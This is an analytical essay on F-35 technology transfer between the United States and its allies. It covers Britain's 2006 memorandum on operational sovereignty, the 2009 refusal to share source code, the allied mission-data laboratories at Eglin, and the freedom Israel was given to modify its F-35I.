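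Congress also declared, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2007, that the defense secretary should share F-35 technology with Britain "consistent with the national security interests of both nations". This was a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that does not bind the Pentagon.

### The December memorandum

In early December the Defence Committee was still unsatisfied. FlightGlobal reported that the committee had advised ministers to refuse to sign without the required guarantees. If Britain did not receive them by the end of the year, the committee wanted the ministry to switch most of its F-35 effort and money to a fallback aircraft.

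Drayson signed the deal in Washington on December 12, alongside Gordon England, the deputy defense secretary. He announced that he had "received the necessary assurances from the US on technology transfer", according to *Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal* (2006). The ministry now defined operational sovereignty as enough control over essential aspects of the aircraft for Britain to operate it whenever it chose throughout its life. According to FlightGlobal, Drayson said this required Britain to be able to fit the jet into its own forces, operate, maintain, repair and upgrade its fleet, and certify the aircraft as safe. He also told reporters that Britain would not need an American in its operational chain of command.

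The British definition has since narrowed. In December 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain could operate its F-35s "at the time and place" of its choosing and could procure critical capabilities to be located in Britain (Parallel Parliament, *F-35 Aircraft*, 2025). That definition does not include upgrades.

| Date | Speaker or text | Tasks | Independence demanded or promised |
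|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Defence Committee | maintain, upgrade | "independently" |
| March 2006 | Drayson | integrate, upgrade, operate, sustain | "without recourse to others" |
| March 2006 | Gates, for Australia | operate, support | "guaranteed access" to data and technology |
| May 2006 | Bush and Blair | operate, upgrade, employ, maintain | "operational sovereignty", with sensitive technology protected |
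| December 2006 | British defence ministry | integrate, operate, maintain, repair, upgrade, certify | control over essential aspects |
| December 2025 | Pollard | operate, locate critical capabilities in Britain | time and place of Britain's choosing |

The memorandum covered all the partners, who signed it between November 2006 and February 2007, and the State Department later published it. Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause that appears to come from the memorandum. Under that clause, each state would list its national requirements for production, maintenance and further development in a procurement request, and only the contracting officer could give contractual instructions to the contractors. Britain would therefore request and pay for an upgrade through the program instead of having British engineers make it.

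### Which demand the settlement met

The public evidence suggests that Britain got an assured ability to operate and upgrade its jets, but not a general right to the source code. Neither the Bush–Blair statement nor the American announcement of the signing, Air Force Print News' *DOD, U.K. sign next stage JSF agreement* (2006), uses the words "source code". The contracting clause, the continued need for export licenses and Britain's reported decision not to seek design authority also support this reading.

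However, when reporters asked Drayson on the day of the signing whether the technology transfers included source codes, he said they did, according to DefenceTalk's *UK signs memo with US on Joint Strike Fighter* (2006). His answer deserves some weight because he was the minister who had just signed. But DefenceTalk paraphrases it in a single sentence, without specifying which code he meant, when Britain would receive it or whether Britain could modify it. He may have meant only the portions that Britain needed for certification or for its own weapons. Three years later the United States refused the source code to every partner, so Britain probably had not secured all of it in 2006.

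Moore and colleagues instead treat access to the source code as an issue that the two governments resolved in 2006 and the United States reopened in 2009. That would mean Washington went back on its word. This is possible, but it is an inference from statements about operational sovereignty, which are also compatible with Washington having kept the code all along.

The annexes could settle the question, but the two governments planned to classify them, and their contents are not public. John Schreiber, who ran the program's international affairs, told Flight International that the documents met the partners' requirements for operational sovereignty but that there were "still a few things to do mid-2007". The Defence Committee welcomed the assurances but had doubts about how they would work in practice. In its 2007 reply, quoted by DefenceTalk, the government promised to monitor progress "very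 closely before committing to purchase aircraft".

### How credible was the threat to leave?

Britain could have left the programme in 2006 at a tolerable cost. By that March, the Ministry of Defence had spent £560 million on the F-35, compared with the roughly £12 billion it expected to pay for new carriers and their aircraft. It was still planning the two ships, whose design had room for the catapults and arrestor gear that a conventional carrier fighter needs.

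Britain would have struggled to find another aircraft for its carriers. The French Rafale was already in service and cost about $60 million, against more than $100 million for the vertical-landing F-35, according to Giovanni de Briganti, a Defense-Aerospace writer who favored the Rafale. By his figures, Britain would have saved about $6 billion on 150 aircraft. But the Rafale could not land vertically, was easier for radar to detect, and had less advanced sensors. The chief executive of BAE Systems suggested a carrier version of the Eurofighter Typhoon, but nobody had built one. Either aircraft would also have made it harder for Britain to fight alongside American forces, which was one of the main goals of its defense policy.

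British industry also had a lot to lose. BAE was the largest foreign company in the program and hoped for around £14 billion in F-35 contracts. It did most of its business in the United States, so a bitter British exit could have hurt its other work there too.

American officials seem to have understood this. FlightGlobal's *Programme office hopes to seal MoU deals by year-end* reports that by November, before the Defence Committee issued its warning, the program office had told reporters that Britain was on track to sign. Drayson himself had said in March that he expected the technology transfer to go ahead.

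Britain's threat not to sign the memorandum on time was much more believable than a threat to leave, and a late signature would still have hurt the program. Britain was the only Level I partner and accounted for 150 of the 710 aircraft that the partners intended to buy. Program officials hoped that a deal with Britain would lead to similar ones with the other partners, some of whom would struggle to get political approval at home without one. Britain risked little by signing, since the memorandum, Warwick reported, did not commit anyone to buy a jet. Drayson could therefore accept assurances that he could not publish and still threaten later not to buy.

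## 2009: the United States refuses the source code to every partner

Three years after Drayson signed, the program office announced that Britain would not get the source code. Jon Schreiber, still the office's head of international affairs, told Reuters on November 23, 2009 that no country besides the United States would get it. "That includes everybody," he said. The Congressional Research Service reprinted the interview almost in full a month later. The refusal covered all eight partners and Israel, which wanted the technology as part of a possible purchase of up to 75 jets.

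As a substitute, Schreiber said, the United States would set up a "reprogramming facility", probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, to make software changes and send new "operational flight programs" to everyone flying the jet. An operational flight program is compiled core software, so partners would receive finished upgrades without the means to write their own. Schreiber said this met all the partners' requirements, though he admitted that nobody was completely happy with it. Partners later also got laboratories for their mission data.

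Britain's Ministry of Defence replied two weeks later that it had the data it needed "at this stage of the programme" and was confident of receiving whatever its operational sovereignty required in future. It added that this "remains the basis of the agreements" of 2006, according to Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. The headline goes further than the ministry's statement, which mentions only "data" and not code.

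### How both governments could claim consistency

That wording let both governments say that nothing had changed. The United States could argue that upgrades from Florida would satisfy the Bush–Blair statement, and Britain could say it would get the data it needed, without publicly specifying which data. The refusal is much harder to reconcile with Drayson's remark in 2006 that the transfers included source codes. Defense Industry Daily noted reports that the Americans were backtracking.

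Some British companies do seem to have received parts of the code. *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime* (Moore, Ito and colleagues, 2011) collected the views of nine industry representatives and seven British officials working on or closely following the F-35. One company representative said the firm had struggled to get source code from the United States but eventually received what it needed. Another said their firm had never been given access to the software. The United States may therefore have released parts of the code for particular jobs while refusing to give any government the whole.

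The officials disagreed about how well the 2006 settlement protected Britain. One described a bilateral document, signed alongside the memorandum, that Britain considered "morally, if not legally, binding" and brought up during disputes. Another said that some agreements on code access were in writing but doubted that Britain would get all the software it needed.

Britain also had little reason to contest the refusal in 2009. It had agreed that March to buy its first three jets, for testing, so it had no F-35s in service to upgrade. James Arbuthnot, who chaired the Commons Defence Committee, told the researchers that many other issues took priority, though the code could become important as the main purchase approached.

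Britain had another reason for restraint because the Senate was about to hold what was expected to be its final hearing on the defence trade treaty that Bush and Blair had signed in 2007. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) quotes a congressional source who warned that if Britain got the treaty and then snubbed the jet over source code, it would seem to be jeopardising the special relationship. The Senate approved the treaty in 2010, but it did little for the F-35. British officials complained to Moore and colleagues that it exempted many of the jet's components.

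### Why Washington kept the code

People usually give five reasons for the refusal: secrecy, the risk of leaks, the need for a common configuration, Lockheed Martin's property rights, and American leverage. In the 2009 coverage, the people running the program cited only the need for a common configuration. Secrecy has some official support because the Bush–Blair statement had promised to protect the jet's sensitive technologies, but Schreiber did not give it as a reason in his published remarks. Observers and analysts inferred the other three.

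There was a clear case for secrecy. Joel Johnson, an analyst at the aerospace consultancy Teal Group, told Reuters that the code controlled everything from weapons integration to radar to flight dynamics. Hunt (2025) argues in *Access denied?* that Russia and China would very much want a copy because it would expose the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses. For example, an engineer who could read the fusion module might learn which faint signals it discards as noise and how to produce similar ones.

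This is a good reason to guard the most sensitive parts of the code, but less obviously a reason to withhold all of it. The routines that pass a target to a missile probably reveal less than the ones that interpret radar returns. Some manufacturers have shared selectively. Hunt reports that the French company Dassault risked opening some of the Rafale's "black boxes" for India, and that Lockheed Martin did the same, within limits, for Israel. The United States was also willing to share other F-35 secrets. In the same interview, Schreiber said Singapore had just signed a security agreement that would let it receive classified information about the jet.

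The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that hold the source code. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of losing its copy in a given year, the risk of a leak that year would be 1 percent with one holder and almost 9 percent with nine (the United States and its eight partners). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a program might refuse the code even to allies it trusts.

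Unnamed observers did raise this concern in 2009. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* quotes one who said that sharing the code would turn the British jet into a "Trojan Horse", because British firms employed citizens of other European countries and Washington did not know whether it could trust them. A year earlier, the Pentagon's inspector general had reported that advanced F-35 technology "may have been compromised" by unauthorized access at BAE Systems facilities and in its computers. But *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* notes that the inspector general mainly criticized the Pentagon, whose security agency could have done more to collect and analyze BAE's audit reports.

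The risk of leaks was a stronger reason to withhold the code from all eight partners than from Britain alone, which already shared nuclear and intelligence secrets with the United States. But an exception for Britain would have been awkward because the other seven had signed the same production memorandum and could have asked for equal treatment.

The official reason was that everyone should fly the same tested software. John Kent, a Lockheed Martin spokesman, told Reuters that the partners recognized how complex and integrated the software was, and that the plan was to upgrade the jets "as an operational community". He said this would keep the aircraft current and affordable.

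The program's later record supports Kent. The program has struggled to finish even one common version of the core software, and several national versions would have multiplied that work. One of the British company representatives also doubted that Britain could integrate weapons effectively even with the code. Britain might have had to pay for its own facility in the United States, with no role there for British industry.

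But a common configuration only requires control over who changes the software, so it does not explain why partners could not read the code. They could have done so in a secure room in Florida, perhaps, to certify the aircraft as safe or find out why something failed. One British company representative expected that firms without access would not fully know what the jet's systems were doing when those systems failed. Concerns about secrecy and leaks better explain the refusal to let partners read the code.

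Lockheed Martin's property rights could have been an obstacle even if Washington had wanted to share the source code. Hunt describes the core software as specifically in the company's purview, and says that BAE knows how its own equipment plugs into the jet but not what happens "behind the panel". Still, Schreiber presented the refusal as a decision by the American government, which could have tried to buy the right to share the software.

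British firms often could not tell whether they had been refused for security or commercial reasons. One told Moore and colleagues that an American company had excluded it from F-35 software work on security grounds, and that neither the company nor the US government ever gave it a clear explanation. The firm suspected that the real reason was commercial. Arbuthnot did not think Washington had a policy of using export controls as a trade barrier, and blamed unhelpful individuals in different parts of the government.

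American leverage is the hardest reason to test, because officials would be unlikely to admit it. Arbuthnot thought Britain would be "at the mercy of the U.S." if it could not upgrade the jet without American approval. As minister for defence procurement in 1996, he had already believed that Britain should leave the project unless it was guaranteed access to critical items such as source codes.

Arbuthnot's main example was Meteor, an air-to-air missile made by the European company MBDA. MBDA would need access to the F-35's software to integrate the missile itself. One British official expected Washington to refuse and to ask for Meteor's software instead, so that Americans could do the work. That arrangement would have given the United States a say in when the missile reached the jet and let it see how the missile worked.

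Secrecy and a common configuration are enough to explain the refusal, and either would have left partners just as dependent, giving Washington this leverage even if it had not sought it. To show that leverage was the motive, we would need a case in which Washington withheld a routine upgrade to win a concession on something else. No such case could have involved British F-35s in 2009, because Britain did not have any yet.

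### Did the restrictions hurt the United States?

In both British studies, Cranfield University researchers argued that American transfer rules harmed the United States. They were writing mostly about ITAR licensing, not source code. Their 2011 interviews illustrate how the harm could occur.

Interviewees generally said that Washington took six to nine months to process an F-35 request, and a British firm had to send its request through the American company it worked for. Firms therefore stuck with suppliers that already had approval, and those suppliers could raise their prices because they knew nobody would replace them. When one supplier's plant burned down, its British customer chose to wait for it to rebuild rather than ask Washington to approve another. Another firm said that licensing delays had added a year and tens of millions of dollars to the redesign of one piece of equipment.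 Lockheed Martin and the US government would eventually pay much of this cost in the price of the aircraft. One company representative guessed that ITAR had raised that price by 30 percent, but this large figure is only one person's rough estimate.

The researchers also thought that allies would start avoiding American technology. Arbuthnot told them he would encourage British industry to "design around" ITAR. A 2009 study they cite, by Bialos, Fisher and Koehl, found that European firms were already doing so where the American component was not much better. The Pentagon agreed with much of this. Its 2010 defense review, quoted in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, described the export control system as a Cold War relic that impeded cooperation with allies and was "a potential national security risk".

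The best reply is that none of the eight partners withdrew over the code. Moore and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their experience of the American rules made them question the value of joining American-led programs. Industry representatives averaged 3.5 and officials 4.1, so most of these frustrated people still thought participation worthwhile. Their ratings were also milder than their stories when they were asked whether American requirements had caused major delays, with industry averaging 6.0 and officials 5.3. Several said they could not easily separate the effects of ITAR from the ordinary trouble of a complex military project.

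This reply is fairly strong for the F-35, but the sample was tiny, and everyone in it was already heavily involved with the program, so it could not include firms that had stayed away. Partners may also have stayed because leaving had become too expensive. One official thought that Britain would not have enough operational sovereignty over the jet but was too far in to change course, and another said it would "think twice" about this type of project again.

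If the refusal did hurt the United States, the harm may have come with the next generation of fighters. Britain, Italy and Japan, which all fly the F-35, are now developing one together under the Global Combat Air Programme. Hunt reports that speakers from all three countries told a London conference in May 2025 that each would be able to develop its own version, with unrestricted access to systems and software. Hunt allows that it could be a coincidence that all three already fly the American jet.

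The Cranfield argument is also weaker against the source code decision than against ITAR in general. Arbuthnot and several officials wanted Washington to put "higher walls" around a smaller number of truly sensitive items, and the F-35's core software would presumably be one of them. Someone could accept nearly everything the interviewees said about bearings and paperwork and still refuse to share the code.

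### What the Pentagon itself does not own

A partner that wants something from the F-35 may need two separate permissions, one from the US government to release it and one from its owner to use it. One British team designing a component could not get the operating temperatures and margins it needed, and its representative told Moore and colleagues that the obstacle was ITAR, not intellectual property. The Pentagon has had the opposite problem. It doesn't need permission to see American secrets, but it has lacked the rights to use some of the contractors' work.

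In 2019 a dispute with Lockheed Martin over who owned nine algorithms delayed the Pentagon's work to put F-35-in-a-Box, a computer model of the jet, into a government simulator (Host 2019). The program had to complete this step of its own testing before the Pentagon could approve full-rate production.

The problem goes back to the original contract. The Pentagon did not obtain the rights to the F-35's sustainment data because it then favored Total System Performance, an approach in which one contractor looked after a weapon for its whole life. *Allvin* (Losey, 2025) reports that Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called this "acquisition malpractice" in 2023 and said the approach gave the contractor "a perpetual monopoly".

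Mechanics need these data much as someone repairing a car needs the manual, according to GAO. Without rights to the data and the parts, the military has to wait for the manufacturer. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* (2025) describes the Pentagon as wholly dependent on manufacturers' stocks and delivery schedules for some of its most important weapons, and lists the F-35 among the systems whose maintenance has suffered.

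In March 2023 more than 10,000 F-35 components were waiting for repair, and only about 55 percent of the American fleet was mission capable, according to Shephard Media's *GAO report reveals critical F-35 maintenance challenges impacting US fighter readiness*. The mission capable rate has fallen further since. Missing data rights only partly explain these problems, because the program also set up repair depots late and has had parts shortages and software trouble. GAO found that the lack of technical data had slowed repairs, but these figures don't measure by how much.

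The Pentagon has been slow to fix this. In 2023 GAO recommended that the Pentagon work out which intellectual property the services needed to take over more of the maintenance, what it would cost and when they could get it. By March 2026 the Pentagon had only partly done so. Its current recovery plan includes $7.3 billion for spare parts and materials and $3.1 billion for more depot capacity. But the plan doesn't address the missing contractor-owned data, according to defence-industry.eu's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*. Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had implemented 14 of the 46 recommendations GAO had made on F-35 maintenance and support since 2014.

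The Air Force says it has done better with its next fighter, the Boeing F-47. General David Allvin, then its chief of staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2025 that the service had "more ownership of the tech base" and owned the mission systems. The government had set the jet's reference architecture, the rules for how its parts fit together, so that other companies could compete to supply upgrades. Losey reports that Allvin thought this would make upgrades quicker and easier than on the F-35. That is plausible, but it will not really be tested until the Air Force wants to repair or upgrade the jet without Boeing.

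If the Air Force owns the F-47's mission systems, it may be able to share them with allies without first buying the rights from Boeing, but it can also refuse. President Trump has suggested that the United States might eventually export the jet with "10% degraded capability". Hunt warns against reading much into an offhand remark, but if Trump meant it, foreign buyers would get a worse aircraft than the American one, something the United States has never said about the F-35.

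## 2010 to 2020: laboratories for allied threat data, and Israel's exception

When the United States refused to share the source code in 2009, it promised to send its partners finished updates from Florida. Over the next decade, five partners also got laboratories there where their own staff could write mission data, the files that define what the jet's sensors look for. They still could not change the core software. Meanwhile, Israel, which had never joined the partnership, got permission to add its own software and equipment to its jets.

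*Eglin getting two new F-35 labs* (Tortorano, 2015) describes the partner laboratories as a compromise, which Lieutenant General Chris Bogdan, the head of the F-35 program, disclosed in October 2014. The American laboratory had too much work, and the partners wanted source code to adapt the data to their own needs. The compromise gave partners control over their threat libraries without reversing the 2009 decision, because they could write mission data without the source code.

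### How a mission data file is made

In April 2010, the Air Force activated the squadron at Eglin Air Force Base that runs the American laboratory. By 2015 the laboratory had cost $300 million and had 140 staff, half of them paid for by the Navy. Its officers told Tortorano that F-35 mission data was about twice as large as the F-22's and ten times as large as the F-15's.

Work on a file begins with analysts gathering intelligence on the radars, missiles and aircraft that a pilot might meet in one region, including friendly forces and airliners. Engineers then model each signal, describing features such as its frequency and pulse timing precisely enough for a computer to recognize it. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *Joint F-35 electronic warfare squadron stands up*, engineers were already building these threat models in 2010, a year before the laboratory's F-35 hardware was due.

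Each model has to be accurate and distinct from the others. If the model of a missile battery's radar also fits a fishing boat's radar, the pilot may mistake the boat for a threat or dismiss a real missile battery.

Programmers then build the file from these models. They also write *scan schedules*, which divide time between the radar and the jet's passive receivers. The Pentagon's test director told the Senate that a good schedule ensures the jet detects, locates and correctly identifies a threat's signal (*Statement by J. Michael Gilmore*, 2016).

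The team then tests the complete load for the region on real F-35 electronics in a laboratory. Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* describes simulators feeding threat signals into the aircraft's electronic warfare equipment while a central computer runs the scenario. Staff watch a copy of the cockpit display to see what a pilot would see. After that, test pilots are supposed to fly with the load, because a laboratory can't reproduce everything that happens in the air.

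Finally, staff encrypt and package the files and send them to the squadron. Mission planners combine them with the route, targets, weather and tactics for a particular flight, according to DVIDS, and the crew loads the result onto the jet. When the pilots return, they review their recordings and report problems to the programmers, who use the reports to improve the next version.

A routine mission data file takes about three months to produce. In 2024 the US Navy sent the carrier Abraham Lincoln and its F-35 squadron to the Middle East earlier than planned. NAVAIR's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2024) reports that programmers finished a file for them, with more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, in six weeks. It still arrived two weeks after the squadron did.

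Small, urgent changes can be faster. The War Zone's *More Top Secret F-35 Stealth Fighter Data Given To NATO Members* retells an American colonel's story about patrols near Russia. His jet picked up a Russian SA-20 air-defense system but did not identify it, possibly because the system was operating in a mode kept for wartime. The jet flagged the signal, troops updated the data and loaded it, and NATO aircraft could then recognize and locate the system. Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* reports that such an update normally takes days or weeks, and describes a planned trial of a system that would do it within hours.

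A new version of the core software causes the longest delays. Risma, in *F-35 mission data programmers recognized by AF*, compares the core software to a phone's operating system and mission data to its apps and contact list. In 2017, programmers had to rewrite all the mission data for every new version, using a tool with no "edit" or "save as" function. This explains why DOT&E expected the first mission data load for Block 3F, the last software version of the development phase, to take 12 to 15 months. Loads for other regions would follow about every three months.

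Partners with their own laboratories may have to do the same rebuilding.

### Weaknesses in the American laboratory

DOT&E criticized the American laboratory for years, mainly because it could not simulate enough radars at once. In a war, an F-35 may pick up signals from several missile batteries, search radars and aircraft at once. A load that can tell three signals apart in the laboratory might confuse them when there are thirty, so the laboratory needs many signal generators, each producing realistic pulses.

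The Pentagon recognized the problem in 2012 and set aside $45 million for upgrades, but the program office failed to order the equipment in time. A study the office sponsored in 2014 recommended 16 to 20 generator channels for each of the laboratory's two test lines. In April 2016 Gilmore told senators that without the upgrades, American F-35s would be "at substantial risk of failure" against the modern threats they were built to defeat.

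In an exercise that year, the laboratory took twice as many working hours as the Air Force standard to respond to a new threat, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, its review of fiscal 2017. The laboratory lacked hardware, and its staff had no quick way to find entries that could be mistaken for each other. Lockheed Martin began delivering Block 3F jets in September 2017 with an early load that the laboratory had only partly tested. The laboratory did not expect to finish the full set of five regional loads until December 2019.

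The upgrade finally came in 2019 and raised each test line from three high-quality channels to eight, half the lowest number the 2014 study had recommended. A better programming tool had arrived in 2018, but DOT&E still found the tools cumbersome in fiscal 2020. DOT&E also reported that the program office had cut funding for flight tests of new mission data, which left only the laboratory tests that DOT&E considered inadequate.

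Partners that write their own mission data have to solve the same problems with fewer people, though they may have had better equipment. Gilmore told the Senate that the laboratory then being built for the partners would be more capable than the American one at the time of the jet's main operational tests. He had a reason to make the American laboratory look bad, because he was asking Congress to fix it, but he was also in a good position to know.

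### Two laboratories for five partners

In May 2016 the Air Force set up the F-35 Partner Support Complex at Eglin to provide allies with mission data, training and laboratory space. Farr's *Eglin activates F-35 Partner Support Complex* quotes its director as saying at the time that the partners had "no indigenous capability to create mission data". American staff made the files for them. Eglin Air Force Base's *53rd Wing delivers F-35 mission data file to Norway* describes one delivery.

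Australia, Canada and Britain planned the first shared laboratory, known as ACURL after its members' initials. Canada withdrew after its 2015 election to reconsider its fighter plans, so Australia and Britain split the cost equally. AIN reports that the laboratory had been producing files since June 2018, although it officially opened in February 2020. By then it was a $200 million facility with more than 100 staff, including Lockheed Martin employees, according to AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020). Its Australian engineering commander said the team had had little or no F-35 experience two years earlier.

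The laboratory has grown since. Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line* reports that the company received a contract worth up to $213.3 million to support the laboratory and add another production and test line by July 2027. In April 2024 the British and Australian air forces gave their teams there the name of a dormant unit, No. 80 Squadron. Canada, which had by then decided to buy the jet, sent two officers that summer. In *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*, King expects the Canadian group to grow to more than 20.

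Norway and Italy share a smaller laboratory on the same base. It opened in June 2019, and the Pentagon formally accepted it in September 2021, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *Norway Italy Reprogramming Lab Formally Accepted* (2021). Its construction cost is not public, but two Lockheed Martin contracts to maintain and support it until December 2022 totaled about $30.6 million. The first Italian arrived at Eglin in 2017. Aronson reports that the Italian team, which had grown to eight people, eventually finished a file on its own, ahead of schedule. The team's leader said the work would have taken much longer without American training.

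The partners' staff can decide which threats a file covers, how the jet recognizes them and how its sensors search for them. They cannot change the fusion module or add a missile.

They also have to do this work in the United States. According to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex*, American policy bars the supported countries from running independent tests outside the continental United States. American security rules reserve certain functions for US citizens to protect critical technology. The supported countries pay the complex's entire cost.

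The wing's staffing figures suggest that the five partners are not equally independent. The wing lists 40 British and 20 Australian service members working with 30 Americans in one laboratory, but only eight Italians and seven Norwegians working with 35 Americans in the other. Britain and Australia can probably do much of the work themselves, while Norway and Italy can direct it but could hardly keep their laboratory running without American help.

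Any of these countries would also find it difficult to hide a file's contents from Washington, because Americans work in the building and on the test equipment. This may not matter for a Russian radar that every ally wants to recognize, but it would matter more if a partner wanted its jets to treat some American or allied system as a threat.

### How the other users get their data

Countries without a laboratory of their own use a third one at Eglin, where 40 Americans make mission data for them. The wing lists these countries as Denmark, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Poland and Belgium. Under an earlier plan, which Tortorano reported in 2015, Japan and Israel were to use a separate center at Point Mugu, a naval air station in California.

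Getting a laboratory depended on whether a country would pay for it and send people to Florida to staff it, preferably with another country to share the bill. It did not depend on partner level. The Netherlands, a Level II partner, agreed to contribute more than six times as much as Norway, a Level III partner, yet Americans write the Dutch files while Norway has a half share in a laboratory.

In May 2026 the Air Force closed the Partner Support Complex as a unit and gave its work to a new one, the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron (Brown, 2026, *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC*). *Why Eglin's New Warfare Squadron Matters Worldwide* (Mid Bay News, 2026) attributes the reorganization to the growth of the international mission, so the allied laboratories presumably continue to operate much as before.

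### Wider access to F-35 secrets within NATO

The United States has also told its NATO allies more about what the jet can do. In 2024 General James Hecker, who commanded both the US Air Force in Europe and NATO's air forces, said allies had been "read into" certain F-35 *special access programs*, which have extra security rules for information the United States considers too sensitive for ordinary classified channels. By that April, twelve NATO members had F-35s or had ordered them, and Greece soon joined them.

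Hecker said the change helped allies combine the F-35 with older fighters. A planner who does not know how far away an F-35 can detect a missile battery can't easily decide where to put the F-16s that will follow it. Hecker linked the wider access to a general loosening of US limits on sharing information with allies after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States shared 30 points of interest a month from its space systems with NATO allies before the invasion, and 3,000 a month by 2024.

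Hecker did not name the programs, so it is hard to judge how much the allies learned. The interviewer had asked whether they had enough access to mission data files, but in the remarks The War Zone published, Hecker talked about access to information on what the jet can do. That information helps an air force use the jet well but does not let it change anything. Washington was still willing to relax its secrecy about the F-35 when a war made cooperation more urgent, but there is no sign that this extended to the source code.

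### What Israel was allowed to add

Israel wanted to put its own equipment on the jet because it did not expect stealth to protect the aircraft for its whole life. A senior Israeli air force official told Aviation Week that stealth would be good for five to ten years, while the aircraft would serve for 30 to 40. Israel therefore needed electronic warfare equipment it could improve quickly. The National Interest's *Israel's F-35I Adir* quotes the official, "We can make do with adding more software", and reports that the American government was not enthusiastic.

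The United States eventually agreed to much of what Israel wanted. In 2012 Lockheed Martin received a contract to alter the first Israeli jets so they could carry electronic warfare equipment made by Israel's Elbit Systems, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lockheed Martin F-35 “Adir”*. Adir, Hebrew for "mighty one", is the Israeli name for the aircraft, also called the F-35I.

In April 2016 state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries confirmed that it would install its own command and control software on top of the F-35's basic programming. The War Zone's *Israel Is Getting a Single F-35 Test Jet Unlike Any Other* reported in 2017 that no other country in the program had permission to modify the aircraft at this level. Israel has not explained what the software does. According to The War Zone, it probably links the jet to Israeli networks and could support Israeli radios and jammers.

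The details of the interface are secret, but the F-35's general design suggests how it might work. The jet's applications exchange messages through controlled interfaces, as Lemons and colleagues described. An Israeli application could receive certain messages from the core software, such as a target's location, and send messages back. Its programmers would need to know the format of those messages but would not need to see the code that produces them. Once Lockheed Martin had built the connection, Israel could rewrite its application as often as it liked, but it would have to go back to Lockheed Martin for any information the interface did not provide.

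Israel also negotiated the following:

- a specially built test aircraft, which Lockheed Martin expected to deliver by 2020, so that Israel could try out its modifications without taking jets from combat squadrons
- heavy maintenance in Israel, including overhauls of engines and airframe parts that other users have to send to designated sites abroad
- Israeli weapons, with the SPICE guided bomb planned for the jet's internal bay and the Delilah missile a likely addition
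- Israeli cyber defenses for the jet's networks, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Set To Build Its Own Cyber Defenses For F-35 Fleet*
- the ability to operate without ALIS, the American logistics system, which other countries were uneasy about because it sent their data to the United States

An Israeli officer complained to Defense News in 2016 that ALIS "was built for countries that don't have missiles falling on them". An air force under missile attack cannot count on a connection to servers abroad or send its jets to Italy for an overhaul.

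### Does Israel have the source code?

Israel probably did not receive the F-35's source code, at least for the core software. The 2009 refusal explicitly covered Israel, and the Jewish Virtual Library states that Israel may not alter the aircraft's software code. The War Zone wrote in 2017 about Israel's "access to the software and mission systems architecture", but this need not mean access to the source code. A country can know which parts of a system exist and how they communicate without having the code itself.

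The contracts are more persuasive evidence about a classified agreement than an online encyclopedia. In February 2018 the Pentagon disclosed a $148 million contract under which Lockheed Martin would certify weapons unique to Israel, supply modification kits and analyze electronic warfare, as part of an Israeli version of the jet's software package. Janes reports the contract but says it did not identify the Israeli systems. A later contract for weapons certification and engineering put 72 percent of the work in Fort Worth and 25 percent in Israel, according to Shephard Media's *Israel to gain additional support services from Lockheed Martin for F-35I Adir*.

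Israel was still paying for this kind of help in 2026. That April, the Pentagon announced an $11.4 million contract for Lockheed Martin to continue modifying the F-35I's software until March 2030 (Chomsky, *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to advance software modifications for Israel's F-35I Adir*). Israel would have less reason to hire Lockheed Martin if it had the core source code and permission to change it.

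The contracts don't establish whether Israel has the source code, because a country could hold the code and still want help from the manufacturer's engineers. Israel may have seen parts of the code, as some British companies did. It presumably has the source code for the software its own industry wrote, and people may sometimes mean this when they claim that Israel has "the code".

### Why Israel got more freedom than Britain

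Britain paid about forty times as much toward the F-35's development as Israel is thought to have paid, but Israel got more freedom to modify the jet.

| | Britain | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Payment toward development | $2,056 million | about $50 million |
| Staff in the program office during development | ten | none |
| Mission data | written by its own staff in a shared laboratory in Florida | supported by American staff at Eglin |
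| National software on the jet | none publicly known | added on top of the core software |
| National weapons | tested as part of the common program | added under separate contracts |
| Heavy maintenance | designated sites, some abroad | in Israel |
| Core source code | refused in 2009 | refused in 2009 |

Britain did get things that Israel lacked. British officers helped set the jet's requirements, while the Congressional Research Service notes that Israel cannot place staff in the program office and does not receive full technical briefings. Britain also got two of its weapons into the common software. DOT&E lists successful test drops of the British Paveway IV bomb in October 2016 and March 2017, and two firings of the ASRAAM air-to-air missile in 2017. The program included these tests in its ordinary schedule, so Britain did not need its own version of the jet.

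Israel got greater freedom even though it wanted at most half as many aircraft as Britain had planned to buy in 2006. Being outside the partnership gave it an advantage in negotiations. Unlike an exception for Britain, an exception for Israel gave the partners no claim to equal treatment, and Israel could write its demands into the sale itself.

American money does not explain much either. Israel buys its F-35s largely with American military aid, which should make it easier for Washington to refuse a request. The aid is better seen as a sign of strong political support for Israel in Washington, which probably helped. But political support alone does not explain Israel's exception, because Britain also had plenty of it, along with a president's signature on a promise of operational sovereignty.

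Technical skill was necessary, but Britain had it as well. Israeli technicians once repaired a two-seat F-15 by attaching the back half of a retired single-seat one, and British engineers had shown similar skill with the Harrier II. Trust may have counted for more than ability. The War Zone points out that Israel had long fitted its own equipment to American F-15s and F-16s without compromising their secrets, which made it easier to trust. By contrast, Washington had some doubts about security at BAE.

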